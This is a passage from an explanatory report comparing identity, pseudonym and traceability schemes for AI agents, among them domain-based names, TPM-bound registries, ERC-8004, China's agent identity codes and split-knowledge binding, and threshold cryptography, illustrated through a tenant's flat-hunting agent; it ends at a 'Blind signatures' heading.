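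The trade news site Domain Name Wire attributes the Agent Name Service to the domain seller GoDaddy and describes a competitor called DNSid. Identity Digital, which runs domain registries, markets DNSid as a birth certificate for AI agents. Like the Agent Name Service, DNSid relies on domain names and certificates. It also uses a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep so that none can rewrite it alone. DNSid would register each agent to an owner and let other systems verify who that owner is. This is useful to the landlord but may reveal more than Ana wants. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocol, joined the project's advisory council in July. By then, Identity Digital had submitted the design to the IETF.

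Both projects have the advantage that most companies already own a domain name. But if a company stops paying for its name, somebody else can buy it. A landlord who trusted "search.flatfinder.example" last year may be dealing with a different company this year.

### One identity per security chip

Domain names also do little to prevent a *Sybil attack*, in which one party uses many false identities to gain influence or escape limits. The owner of a domain can create thousands of names under it at almost no cost. If a platform enforced R2 separately for each name, anyone with a domain could send a landlord as many requests as they liked.

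Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, proposes to make identities expensive by tying each one to a physical device. Many computers contain a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The manufacturer issues a certificate for a key inside the chip, known as the *endorsement key*. An agent on Ana's laptop would register in five steps:

1. A company called a *registrar* obtains the certificate for the endorsement key and checks it against a list of accepted manufacturers.
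2. The registrar encrypts a random number with the endorsement key's public half. Only that chip can decrypt it.
3. The chip uses the random number to authenticate its replies while it creates a second key, which the agent will use for signing. This proves to the registrar that both keys are in the same chip.
4. The registrar computes a hash of the public endorsement key, which serves as the chip's fingerprint.
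5. A central registry checks whether the fingerprint already belongs to another identity. If it does, the registrar rejects the application. Otherwise the registry issues a permanent identifier.

Resetting the chip doesn't help a cheat. A reset produces a new endorsement key, but the manufacturer hasn't certified it, so no registrar should accept it. Some chips have several certified keys, so Drake allows only one specified type.

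The identifier consists of 20 random consonants, as in "id-qkckh-xxtcw-cxbvp-gpskg". Drake leaves out vowels and digits so that no identifier can spell a word or contain a lucky number. Otherwise, people might register thousands of agents and keep the attractive names.

Several registrars can compete for customers, but there is only one central registry. If there were two, the same chip could obtain an identity from each.

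Agents without a suitable chip can still register, at a lower level of assurance:

| Level | Where the key is | Does another identity require another device? |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A security chip in a computer | Yes |
| Portable | A smart card or security token | Yes |
| Enclave | A protected part of a processor | No |
| Virtual | A cloud provider's key service | No |
| Declared | Ordinary software | No |

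Suppose a security token costs €50. A spammer who wanted to send a landlord 3,000 requests a day without breaking R2 would need 1,000 identities, and the tokens for them would cost €50,000. That would deter most spammers, but an honest deployer would pay the same price per token. If Flatfinder ran agents for 100,000 customers in a data centre and wanted a top-level identity for each, the tokens would cost €5 million.

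The scheme also shuts some honest people out of its higher levels. Ana and Ben can't both register at the highest level from a computer they share. Someone who buys a used laptop may find that its chip is already registered to the previous owner's agent, because the registry never releases a fingerprint. Apple's devices qualify only for the enclave level, so their owners would have to buy a token to register at a higher one. These people could all register at a lower level, but how useful that is depends on the counterparty. A booking platform that treats every level alike gets no protection from Sybil attacks, while one that insists on the top two levels turns away some honest customers. A platform can compromise by accepting agents at lower levels but limiting them to fewer messages, as Drake's own email service for agents already does.

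Protection against Sybil attacks also depends on honest registrars. A corrupt registrar could invent fingerprints for chips that don't exist, and Drake acknowledges that the central registry would detect only duplicates. The remedies are auditing registrars and withdrawing accreditation from corrupt ones.

Drake's most contentious choice is that no registrar, registry or governing body can delete or revoke an agent's identity. The agent can retire its own identity, and a landlord can refuse to deal with the agent. A court could force a registrar out of the system, but that would interrupt service for all the registrar's customers until they moved to another one, so the court couldn't use it to single out one agent. Permanence protects Ana from being silenced by a registry, but it leaves each landlord to find out about fraudsters for himself. It does help a landlord in one way, because an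 agent he blocks can't come back from the same chip under a new identifier.

The permanent identifier also creates a privacy problem for Ana, because the platform, the payment company and the landlord would all see the same 20 letters and could combine their records. Drake intends the identifier to link an agent's activities, but recognises that it may expose the person behind the agent. The central registry stores no contact details. In some cases an agent could prove its level without showing its identifier, but the draft leaves the method to other applications.

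The proposal is an individual draft, meaning the IETF has not adopted it. Drake runs both a registrar, 1id.com, whose software is in beta, and the two services listed as accepting its identities. Drake has tried steps 2 and 3 on four chips, but the registrar still uses an older method in their place.

### ERC-8004

Blockchain registries have no registrar. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed *ERC-8004* in August 2025 as a standard for Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs as well as record payments. The text has since changed, but it still defines three registries.

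The *identity registry* gives each agent a number and a digital token that its owner can transfer or sell. The token points to a file with the agent's name, a description, and the addresses where others can reach it. Anyone can register an agent by sending a transaction to the blockchain, and nobody checks who they are.

The *reputation registry* stores feedback from an agent's clients. In the version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* that uses scores from 0 to 100, an agent signs an authorisation for each client who may rate it. According to the standard's security notes, one party can still use many identities to inflate a fake agent's reputation. The standard leaves others to work out which reviewers to trust.

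The *validation registry* is for independent checks of an agent's work. The agent names a validator and gives it the data it needs. The validator might repeat the work, putting down a deposit that it loses if it reports falsely, or examine a zero-knowledge proof or a hardware attestation. It then records a result between 0 and 100. Ana's landlord could in principle use this registry to find evidence that her agent had kept R1.

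The identity and reputation registries went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and on two other blockchains a few days later. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every entry up to May 13. They found more than 173,000 registered agents, most of them placeholders.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
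| Agents with a valid file and a live service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of manipulating a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The percentages in the second row imply that about 12,000 agents, or 7% of the total, had a valid file and a live address. On Ethereum, nearly half of all registrations came from 446 transactions that each registered several agents, and 1% of the wallets held 58.5% of the agents.

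The reputation scores were no more reliable. Under the rules that Xiong and colleagues found in use, an agent's owner and operators can't rate it, but an owner can get around this by opening a second wallet. Few reviews pointed to a transaction that anyone could verify. Reviewers also measured different things, such as how often an agent was online or how often it succeeded, and a single extreme value could shift an agent's average. The researchers inferred from patterns of coordination that reviewers were Sybils, so they may have flagged some honest ones. But manipulation cost a few cents at most, so the scores are unlikely to be trustworthy.

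By May 13, nobody had launched a validation registry on any of the three main networks, so nobody could use the part of the standard that could provide the strongest evidence about an agent's conduct.

A reputation built on genuine reviews can still mislead a landlord, because the token is transferable. A fraudster could buy a well-reviewed agent from its owner and take over its record. Drake's scheme has the same weakness, since whoever buys a laptop can use the key in its chip, but a token is much easier to sell than a thousand laptops.

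No one can remove a fraudulent agent from the identity registry. The registry exists partly to give agents identifiers that resist censorship, and the blockchain keeps old entries permanently. This permanence also threatens Ana's privacy. Xiong and colleagues used public wallet addresses to match the agents with payments. If Ana's agent paid her deposit from a wallet listed in the registry, anyone who learned that the wallet was hers could see its other payments, including those she made before anyone knew it was hers.

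### China's identity codes

Under China's national standards on agent interconnection, GB/Z 185-2026, approved organisations handle enrolment. The standards were announced on June 26, 2026, according to *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. Two of the seven parts cover identity codes and identity management. The other five cover the overall architecture and how agents describe themselves, find each other, interact and use tools.

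In the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), an *identity registration service provider* verifies an agent, opens an account for it, assigns it a code, and issues credentials. The provider can later update, suspend, reactivate or revoke the registration. Suspension is useful when a complaint against an agent may be false, because the agent can get its old identity back.

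The codes are hierarchical, like telephone numbers, whose first digits identify the country and later ones the area. A counterparty can use the first part of a hierarchical code to work out which organisation to ask about the rest, so no single office has to answer every query. The structure also reveals some information, which Drake avoids by keeping the issuer, date and sequence out of the identifier.

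Each code belongs to a single agent, which makes that agent easy to trace. But the ministry's explanation mentions no limit on how many agents an owner can register. To enforce R2, a platform would still have to find out which codes belong to the same owner.

Before two agents interact, they have to authenticate each other, typically by each signing a random number that the other has chosen. This would protect Ana against someone impersonating a registered letting agency, but her agent would have to identify itself before it could ask whether a flat was still available. Whether that exposes Ana depends on what the credential reveals and on what the provider keeps. China has a separate system for binding agents to people anonymously.

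The standards are currently voluntary guidance. According to SESEC, the Standardization Administration of China plans to make the ones on identity codes mandatory after pilot organisations have tested them. SESEC expects that every agent operating in China, including those from foreign companies, may then need a Chinese code. The administration has not said whether its planned standards on auditing agents and on transactions between agents will be mandatory. In a separate notice, *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), it ordered work on 29 mandatory standards. One of them sets basic security requirements for agent applications, though its title doesn't mention identity codes.

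Testing began before the standards came out. Ma's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* describes the selection of the first pilot organisations in December 2025, including Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom. Organisers handed out the first codes in July 2026, at an event in Beijing to promote the standards. Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026), citing the state broadcaster CCTV, puts the total at more than 2,000 codes for agents in key industries. Zhou's report of the event for the official news agency, *工业和信息化部：依托标准牵引智能体技术创新* (2026), quotes a deputy director of the institute that led the drafting, who mentions the first "nodes" for identity codes but gives no number. The figure of 2,000 therefore comes from state media, not a published ministry count, and it doesn't measure how many of the agents use their codes.

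### Verifiable identifiers for companies

If a company sends an agent, a landlord may care more about the company than about the agent. Many companies already have a *legal entity identifier* (LEI), a 20-character code that banks and regulators use to tell organisations apart. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the system. The LEI also has a digital version, the *verifiable LEI*, a signed credential that a computer can check.

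GLEIF now wants to extend this to agents that make payments. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*, by McConvey (2026), reports on a September paper in which GLEIF describes verified organisational identity as critical to such payments. The model is also meant to show what the agent may do and for how long.

Suppose a letting agency uses an AI agent to collect holding deposits. The agency could sign a grant that allows the agent to request up to €1,000 per flat until the end of June, and attach its verifiable LEI. Ana's agent would follow the signatures from the grant to the agency, and then to an issuer approved by GLEIF. This would show that a real, registered company was asking for the €600. The company might still be dishonest or have no right to let 12 Mill Lane, so R1 would still apply.

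The advantage is that GLEIF doesn't need to build a new register of companies. The system offers little to Ana herself, because a private person looking for a flat has no LEI. She could benefit indirectly if Flatfinder used its own credential to vouch for her agent.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Who can refuse or remove an agent | What is public | Resistance to Sybil attacks | State of adoption |
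|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Name Service | The registration authority; whoever controls the domain | Names, certificates and log entries | Weak, because names under one domain cost almost nothing | Draft specifications with working software |
| DNSid | Whoever controls the domain can withdraw the name | The link to a domain; other systems can verify the owner | Depends on checks on owners | Design submitted to the IETF |
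| Drake's registry | Registrars can refuse weak evidence; nobody can remove an identity | The permanent identifier, but not the chip's fingerprint | Strong at the top two levels if registrars are honest | One engineer's draft, with beta software |
| ERC-8004 | Nobody | Registration files, wallets and feedback | Very weak | In use; about 173,000 registrations by May 2026, mostly placeholders |
| GB/Z 185-2026 | The registration provider | The code and the agent's description, at least to counterparties | Depends on the provider's checks | Voluntary standards; more than 2,000 codes reported by July 2026 |
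| Verifiable LEI | Issuers that GLEIF has approved | The company's registered details | Depends on how hard it is to set up a company | Available to companies; proposed for agents |

ERC-8004 has dozens of times as many registrations as China has issued codes, but the two figures are not comparable. Anyone can register on a blockchain without being checked, while a Chinese code implies that a provider has verified the agent. Neither figure measures whether landlords, shops or banks refuse unregistered agents, and until some of them do, a fraudster has little reason to register.

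Who can remove an agent is partly a political choice. An authority that can revoke a fraudster's identifier within minutes can also revoke one belonging to a journalist's agent or a competitor's. Drake and the designers of ERC-8004 avoid that danger by giving nobody the power, which leaves every counterparty to defend itself. China's system makes removal easy, but its users depend on the provider and the government behind it. For ordinary commerce, an authority that logs its revocations publicly and allows appeals seems a better compromise. Outsiders could then see which agents it had removed, though the log could not force it to reverse a bad decision.

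Resistance to Sybil attacks always depends on something scarce, such as a chip, a company registration or a verified person. The ERC-8004 results are good evidence that a transaction fee of a few cents is too low to create that scarcity. A higher fee would discourage spammers, but people like Ana, who needs only one agent, would also have to pay it.

Any registry that lists companies instead of individual agents could give Ana some privacy. If all of Flatfinder's agents used one registered name, the registry and the platform could not tell from the name which customer was looking at flats in Mill Lane. But the landlord could not tell either, so he could no longer enforce R2 by counting Ana's requests. He would have to rely on Flatfinder, which earns its money from Ana, to count them.

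## Pseudonyms that a lawful authority can trace

If Flatfinder registers one name for all its agents, a landlord can't count Ana's requests, but if it registers Ana under her own name, the platform may find out who she is. A pseudonym could solve both problems. The landlord would see the same made-up identifier whenever one of Ana's agents wrote to him, and somebody else would keep a record linking it to her name in case of a dispute.

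This would be a form of partial anonymity. Anyone who designs such an arrangement has to answer three questions:

- *Who must not learn the name?* For Ana this is the booking platform. Her bank already knows her name and will see the deposit leave her account.
- *What ends the concealment?* It could be a court order or an unpaid debt. The answer can also be "nothing".
- *What can the agent still prove?* A landlord might want proof that a verified person is behind the agent, or that the same person wrote to him yesterday.

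The answers separate partial anonymity from three things that people often confuse with it.

| | Who cannot learn Ana's name | What ends the concealment | What her agent can prove about her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full anonymity | Everyone | Nothing | Nothing |
| Plain pseudonymity | Anyone who hasn't connected the pseudonym with her | A slip by Ana, or good detective work | That the same key holder is writing again |
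| Confidentiality | Everyone except the party she told | A leak, a broken promise or a legal order | Whatever she disclosed, to that party |
| Partial anonymity | The parties the design excludes | The condition the design sets | A chosen fact, such as "a verified person is responsible" |

If the platform copies Ana's passport and promises not to show it to landlords, it offers her confidentiality, but it now has the information she wanted to keep from it. If she signs up as "flathunter99" instead, the platform doesn't get her name, but the landlord has little protection, because nobody has checked that a real person is behind the account and she can drop it after a dispute and open another.

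### Pairwise pseudonyms

A *pairwise pseudonym* is an identifier that stays the same towards one party and differs towards every other. A registry can compute one with a *keyed function*, which mixes its inputs with a secret key:

P = F(k, person, counterparty)

Here k is the registry's secret key, and F could be HMAC-SHA-256, a standard way of combining a key with a hash function. The same inputs always give the same output, but to anyone without k the outputs look like unrelated random numbers. With invented and shortened values, the results might be:

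| Person | Counterparty | Pseudonym |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Booking platform | 9c1f |
| Ana | Landlord of 12 Mill Lane | 27ae |
| Ana | Landlord in Station Road | b503 |
| Ben | Landlord of 12 Mill Lane | e86d |

The landlord of 12 Mill Lane can now enforce R2 by counting the requests from 27ae. Copying the agent doesn't get round the limit, because the function takes the person, not the agent, as its input. He can also block 27ae, and Ana can't come back under another pseudonym unless she manages to register twice. But he can't tell that 27ae and b503 are the same person, even if the two landlords compare records. Cryptographers call two actions *unlinkable* if nobody can recognise that they came from the same source. Ana's requests to different landlords are unlinkable, although each landlord can link the requests they receive from her.

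The secret key k prevents the landlord from finding Ana's name by trial and error. If the registry used an ordinary hash of her name and his, he could hash the name of every resident of the city together with his own and look for 27ae. A laptop could do this for half a million people in about a second. With a keyed function, he can't compute any of the values without k, but the registry or anyone else who holds k can trace everyone.

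The pseudonyms can still be linked in several ways. If the agent signs its messages to both landlords with the same key, they can link its pseudonyms by comparing public keys, so it needs a separate signing key for each counterparty. The booking platform is a bigger problem because it carries the messages. If Ana's agent logs in as 9c1f and its messages show 27ae and b503, the platform can connect all three. To prevent this, the agent would have to encrypt the pseudonym it shows each landlord so that only that landlord could read it.

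Somebody also has to decide what counts as one counterparty. A landlord who lets flats through three companies might see three different pseudonyms for Ana, and her agent could then send that landlord nine requests a day. If all landlords on the platform counted as one counterparty, they could piece together her whole search.

### The August 2026 workshop proposal

Hadfield and colleagues describe a scheme based on pairwise pseudonyms. It came out of a workshop on August 8 and 9, 2026, of 25 people from universities, AI labs, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies.

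An agent would register with a third-party registry, which would tie it to a principal and give it a pairwise pseudonym. The agent could also register an *agent profile* with four kinds of information:

- a "bill of materials" that lists the models the agent uses, the evaluations they have gone through and the company that provides the agent;
- the identity of the principal;
- what the agent may do, and who authorised it;
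- other details that suit the situation, such as a general description of the agent's goal.

Counterparties would choose how much to check. A landlord might ignore identity when Ana's agent asks whether a flat is still available. Before he agrees to a viewing, he might confirm that the agent's pseudonym exists. The payment company might ask for the part of the profile that states the agent's spending limit. Hadfield and colleagues compare this to identity documents, which people need to open a bank account but not to pay in cash.

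Finally, a neutral third party could hold the sensitive data in a *data escrow* and disclose all or part of it in response to due process of law if the agent had caused harm. Hadfield and colleagues think the scheme needs no new legislation or government body and could start with companies adopting existing and proposed standards.

This is a sensible outline, but it leaves open the hardest decision, which is what the registry should require before it reveals who is behind an agent. In one passage, counterparties trace an agent by sending requests to the registry "as necessary", but in another, disclosure requires due process. If a request is enough, anyone with a complaint, real or invented, can unmask Ana, but a landlord who needs a court order may well decide that a €600 dispute isn't worth pursuing.

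The profile could also weaken the pseudonyms. Suppose it describes the goal of Ana's agent as "a two-room flat near the hospital, from July". Two landlords who read that sentence could guess that 27ae and b503 are the same person. The registry should release single fields, or preferably answers such as "yes, this agent may spend €600", which would look the same for thousands of agents.

Unless the scheme gives these jobs to separate organizations, one company could hold the key, the profiles and Ana's name. A thief or a corrupt employee could then get all three from one place.

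### Split-knowledge binding in China

In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe a Chinese national system in which two government bodies each hold part of the link between an agent and its principal. They call this *split-knowledge binding*. One body knows who the person is, the other knows which agents belong to a person it can identify only by number, and businesses know neither.

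China's Ministry of Public Security holds the names, through an identity service it runs for the whole Chinese internet. *New measure to ensure online safety* (Wang, 2025) reports that six government departments released the rules for the service in May 2025. The rules, *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), took effect on July 15. Under them, the service checks people against their legal identity documents and gives each person a network number that contains no readable personal information. People can then prove to a website that they are real without handing over their details. The service is voluntary, but *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns* (Lemos, 2025) reports that privacy and digital rights activists see it as an increase in government control.

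The half with the agents belongs to the State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under China's economic planning agency. If Ana lived in China, she would bind her agent as follows:

1. Ana opens SIC's application, which sends her to the police identity service. The service checks her face and confirms that she is a live person.
2. The service sends SIC a confirmation and a reference number. The reference is a pairwise pseudonym, always the same for Ana towards SIC and different towards any other organisation.
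3. SIC gives Ana a personal identifier without learning her name.
4. Ana installs SIC's *connector*, the software through which her agent reaches the identity system, and registers the agent's public key. The secret key stays with the agent.
5. SIC issues a credential that ties the agent's public key to Ana's personal identifier. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs the .cn domain, gives the agent a public address that looks like an email address.

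Ana goes through the identity check only once. For each further agent, she registers a key and gets another credential. Companies go through a similar process, except that SIC checks them against the national register of organisations.

| | Ana's name | The reference | The agent's key and address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police identity service | Yes | Yes | No |
| SIC | No | Yes | Yes |
| CNNIC | No | No | Yes |
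| Platform and landlords | No | No | Yes |

Only the reference connects the two halves, and it doesn't appear in the credential or anything else the agent shows.

#### What a platform or landlord receives

When Ana's agent calls a service that requires accountability, the connector makes a fresh proof from the credential. The proof shows that a verified principal is behind the agent without revealing who that principal is. The service checks the proof and keeps it. Other services can accept calls without a proof, and those calls leave no such record.

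He and colleagues chose to attach a proof to each call. One proof per session would leave more of the agent's conduct unrecorded, while having the agent sign every message would produce more evidence but also more linkable data. With a proof per call, a landlord can show that the agent contacted his service at five past two. To prove that it lied about Ana's salary, the landlord also needs the message, preferably signed by the agent. The agent can sign messages, but He and colleagues had not yet decided whether it always would.

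Checking every call has another benefit. If SIC revokes a credential, the agent fails its next check.

The design protects Ana's name from businesses much better than it protects her activities. Every service sees the agent's single public address, so the platform, the payment company and the landlords can combine their records and track the agent across services. The system uses a pairwise pseudonym only between the police service and SIC, and businesses never see it. In the workshop scheme, each counterparty would instead see a different identifier. He and colleagues acknowledge that an agent which books one household's appointments may reveal which household it serves under any identity system.

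The address also doesn't help much with R2. Ana can bind ten agents, each with its own address, and a landlord can't count their requests together because services can't see the personal identifier the agents share. For the same reason, a platform can ban one of Ana's agents but not Ana.

Sub-agents cause the opposite problem. If they run through the same connector as the parent agent, they use its key, so nobody can tell from the signatures which of them acted. This suits R2, since all their requests count as one agent's. But if one of twenty sub-agents lies to a landlord, the proof can identify only the group.

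#### How a trace works

Suppose Ana's agent sends a landlord a forged payslip, and he reports it. A trace would then take four steps:

1. The landlord gives the legal authority his stored proof, which identifies the agent.
2. The authority orders SIC to hand over the reference for that agent. SIC doesn't learn the name.
3. The authority orders the police identity service to look up the reference. The service returns Ana's name but doesn't learn which agent the case is about.
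4. The authority puts the two answers together.

The landlord can't skip any of this. If a bound agent took Ana's €600 for a flat that its principal didn't own, she too would depend on an authority willing to act. He et al. defend this by arguing that any private route to a name would also be open to the businesses the system is meant to keep out.

Each agency can log its own step. SIC would record which agent's reference it gave up, when, and on what authority, and the police service would record which reference it looked up and when. But no one, not even an oversight body, can currently combine the logs, because whoever did so would hold both halves of the link. He and colleagues therefore withdraw any claim that every trace can be audited. They suggest creating an oversight body with the power to demand and compare both logs. Even monthly totals would help somewhat, without revealing any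 names. If SIC had released 300 references and the police service had looked up 500 of SIC's, an auditor would have good reason to ask about the other 200.

Ana would not hear about the trace. SIC has only released a number, and the police service has only looked one up, so neither knows that anyone has connected a person with an agent. Only the authority could tell her, and it doesn't have to.

SIC also has more power over Ana than the word "half" suggests. All her agents share the same reference, so SIC can assemble a profile of everything registered to that nameless person, and one order to the police service would add the name. A different reference for each agent would prevent this but would make it harder to revoke all of one person's agents at once. Government agencies can already formally ask SIC to blocklist a principal, which cuts off the principal's agents without revealing who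 the principal is. SIC's procedures forbid it to blocklist a principal on its own initiative, although nothing technical stops it. He and colleagues have not settled which agencies may ask, or whether the principal can appeal.

#### An institutional barrier

The separation between the agencies depends on law and organisation rather than cryptography, so no cryptographic safeguard would stop SIC from complying with an official's improper request. He et al. acknowledge this, and also that China's authorities can lawfully compel both agencies.

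The split still protects better against thieves, corrupt employees and nosy businesses than one register containing everything. SIC's database holds the agents and the police service's holds the names, so a thief who steals only one can't match agents to names. Platforms never have the identity data, so they can't sell or leak it.

This protection is much weaker against the state, and perhaps weaker than the involvement of two agencies suggests. The Ministry of Public Security directs China's police and also runs the identity service that holds the name. When the police trace an agent, SIC is therefore the only outside body whose cooperation the ministry needs. Internal rules may keep detectives away from the identity service, but outsiders can't check that.

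He and colleagues all work for bodies involved in the system. He founded and runs Red Date Technology, which helped develop the platform and holds shares in the joint venture that operates it. The other three work for SIC, CNNIC and the body that manages the register of organisations. They disclose these interests and are unusually frank about the system's weaknesses. But the paper contains no measurements and outsiders cannot inspect the system, so the evidence for how it works is its builders' description.

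The July 2026 paper describes the system as built and under internal testing, with a public launch planned for the third quarter. There seems to be no public report that the launch took place or was called off. He and his colleagues promised to publish figures later, where government rules allow, including how often authorities had traced an agent.

Several other Chinese projects resemble this one but are separate from it, including the national identity codes that Yicai reported on. The *Xiamen Daily* reports in *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026) that a centre for registering and verifying agents began trial operation in Xiamen on September 18, after a similar one in Beijing. That network is a project of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a telecommunications research institute. In October, according to IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026), CNNIC and Alibaba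 Cloud launched a platform that uses domain names, certificates and a transparency log, much like the Agent Name Service. None of these reports mentions separating the principal's name from the agent's record so that businesses cannot see the name.

### Identity escrow and group signatures

Cryptographers have worked on the same problem since the 1980s, and some of their designs make a trace impossible without a particular secret key.

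Joe Kilian and Erez Petrank introduced *identity escrow* in 1998. The term generally means storing the link between a pseudonym and a person so that it can be revealed only under set conditions. In Kilian and Petrank's version, Ana gives the landlord information that he can't read, with a guarantee that an escrow agent could use it to identify her. For example, Ana's agent could encrypt her identity with the escrow agent's public key and send the result to the landlord, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted identity is the one a recognised issuer verified. Without the proof, Ana could encrypt a false name, and the landlord would find out only after a problem with the deposit.

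The escrow agent does nothing until there is a dispute, so it doesn't learn which landlords Ana is dealing with. In the Chinese system, SIC doesn't see every call either, but the AI agent's fixed address links all its calls. Encryption avoids this by using a new random number each time, so two encrypted copies of Ana's identity look no more alike than one of hers and one of Ben's.

*Group signatures*, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst proposed in 1991, build the escrow into the signature. All verified principals could form one group:

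1. Ana joins, and the group's manager issues her a membership credential.
2. Her agent signs a message. The signature contains her encrypted membership and a zero-knowledge proof that the membership is valid.
3. The landlord checks the signature with a public key that is the same for the whole group. He learns that some member signed.
4. If there is a dispute, an *opener* decrypts the membership and identifies Ana.

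The opener should also have to prove that it decrypted correctly. Otherwise it could falsely name Ben and nobody could tell. Cryptographers call this protection *non-frameability*, and in a good scheme it also stops the manager from forging Ana's signature.

Plain group signatures don't meet R2, because the landlord can't tell whether four requests came from one member or from four. The agent would have to add a pairwise pseudonym and prove that the pseudonym belongs to the member who signed.

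The opener is the greater weakness, because a single key opens every signature that any member has ever made. Someone who copies that key can identify people for years without asking anyone, and perhaps without leaving a record.

### Splitting the opener's key

*Threshold* schemes divide the key among several trustees so that none of them can use it alone. The method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, works because two points determine a straight line but one does not.

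Suppose the secret key is 5 and any two of three trustees should be able to use it. Choose a random slope, here 4, and draw the line

f(x) = 5 + 4x

The calculation is modulo 17, which means that numbers wrap round to 0 when they reach 17. The trustees receive the values of the line at 1, 2 and 3:

| Trustee | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + 4 × 1 = 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 + 4 × 2 = 13 | 13 |
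| 3 | 5 + 4 × 3 = 17 | 0 |

The secret is the value of the line at 0. Trustees 1 and 2 can compare their shares to see that the line rises by 13 − 9 = 4 with each step, so its value at 0 is 9 − 4 = 5. Trustees 2 and 3 see it go from 13 to 0, a change of −13, which equals 4 modulo 17. Going back two steps from 13 also gives them 13 − 8 = 5.

One share reveals nothing about the secret. Trustee 1 knows that the line passes through 9 at x = 1, but a line with any starting value from 0 to 16 could pass through that point. If the secret were 0, for example, the slope would be 9, and if the secret were 16, it would be 10. All 17 possibilities are equally likely, just as they were before the trustee received the share. A real scheme uses a number with dozens of digits in place of 17.

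The trustees shouldn't actually put the key back together, since whoever saw it could then open everything. They can decrypt one identity without doing so. Let G be a public point on a mathematical curve, as in the commitment to Ana's deposit, and let the trustees' public key be K = 5G. Ana's agent represents her identity as a point M, picks a random number r, and gives the landlord

R = rG and C = M + rK

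Because K is 5G, rK is the same as 5R. Anyone who can work out 5R can subtract it from C and get M. When the authority brings the landlord's R to the trustees, trustee 1 returns 9R and trustee 2 returns 13R. The authority calculates

2 × 9R − 13R = 5R

and subtracts the result from C. It now has Ana's identity. Neither trustee has revealed a share, and nobody has computed the number 5, so the authority has to come back to them for the next case. (With numbers as small as these it could simply try all 17 keys, which is impossible at full size.) The trustees can also create the shares jointly at the start, so that not even a founder ever knows the whole key.

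In 2006, Stefan Köpsell and two colleagues used threshold group signatures to design a full system of this kind for anonymous internet communication. Its trustees convert the encrypted identity into a form that only the law-enforcement agency can read, so they never learn whom they helped trace. A later paper by He and colleagues describes it as the earlier system most similar to their own and accepts that a threshold design resists abuse better. They did not use one because it would have meant rebuilding the national identity service, which their project had no mandate to do.

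They also claim that their approach has an advantage because an improper demand leaves records at two agencies, while a purely cryptographic split may leave none. This isn't very convincing, because trustees can keep records too, and the agencies' logs are of limited use while nobody is allowed to compare them.

### What an improper trace would take

Suppose a government has no legal grounds to identify who is behind an agent that has been asking landlords awkward questions for a newspaper, but wants to do so anyway. The design of the pseudonym system determines what the government would need.

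| Design | Whose help the government needs | What it can trace with that help | What record may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop proposal | Whoever holds the link, possibly one company | Anyone in that company's records | The company's own log |
| Split-knowledge binding | SIC and the police identity service | One agent for each pair of orders, or everyone if both hand over their databases | Two logs that nobody can currently combine |
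| Identity escrow or group signature with one opener | The opener | One signature at a time, or all of them if it gets the key | The opener's log, or none if someone copies the key |
| 2-of-3 threshold | Any two trustees | One identity at a time, or all of them if two hand over their shares | Up to two trustees' logs, or none once the shares are out |

Splitting the link has a drawback, which invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose that each keeper, independently of the others, gives in to 10% of improper demands and is unavailable for 10% of proper ones.

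| | An improper trace succeeds | A proper trace fails |
|---|---|---|
| One keeper | 10% | 10% |
| Two keepers, both necessary | 1% | 19% |
| Any two of three keepers | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Requiring two keepers instead of one cuts abuse to a tenth but nearly doubles the number of cases in which a landlord's genuine complaint fails. Adding a third keeper brings both figures well below those for a single keeper. This is the main practical argument for a threshold scheme, though He and colleagues point out that institutions across a country would have to manage, replace and recover the keys.

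The figures assume that the keepers act independently. If one government appoints all the keepers and they give in together, an improper trace succeeds 10% of the time in every row. He and colleagues make this objection to threshold schemes, since in practice a state would probably appoint the trustees. They are right, and the objection applies at least as much to two agencies of the same state. Independence is more plausible when the threat is a thief or a bribed employee, because someone who has corrupted one office has usually not corrupted the other.

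A threshold scheme can at least include trustees that one government can't command. A court, a bar association and a body in another country could each hold a share, and with a 2-of-3 rule the government would have to persuade two of them. The police identity service can't be split like this, because it is one ministry's database of names. But foreign trustees could refuse a proper request or take months to answer it, and a state that wants to police its own markets may not accept that.

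The government might also bypass the escrow and ask the bank. If the newspaper's agent had paid a deposit, the bank would have the account holder's name. Escrow limits only the traces made through it, and ordinary records of payments, phone numbers and internet addresses still exist elsewhere.

Anyone who can link a pseudonym to its owner can be pressured to do so. A credential that nobody can trace would avoid this problem, but it would have to deter misuse in another way, such as by limiting how often Ana's agent can use it.

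## Anonymous credentials that limit use without tracing

A landlord who receives a viewing request may not need anyone to be able to identify the sender, as long as somebody he trusts has vouched for the sender and the sender can't flood him with messages. An *anonymous credential* can give him both assurances. An issuer gives the credential to a customer it knows, and the customer later shows it in a form that even the issuer can't recognise. Unlike a traceable pseudonym, it leaves no link between name and request for a thief to steal or a government to demand.

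### Blind signatures

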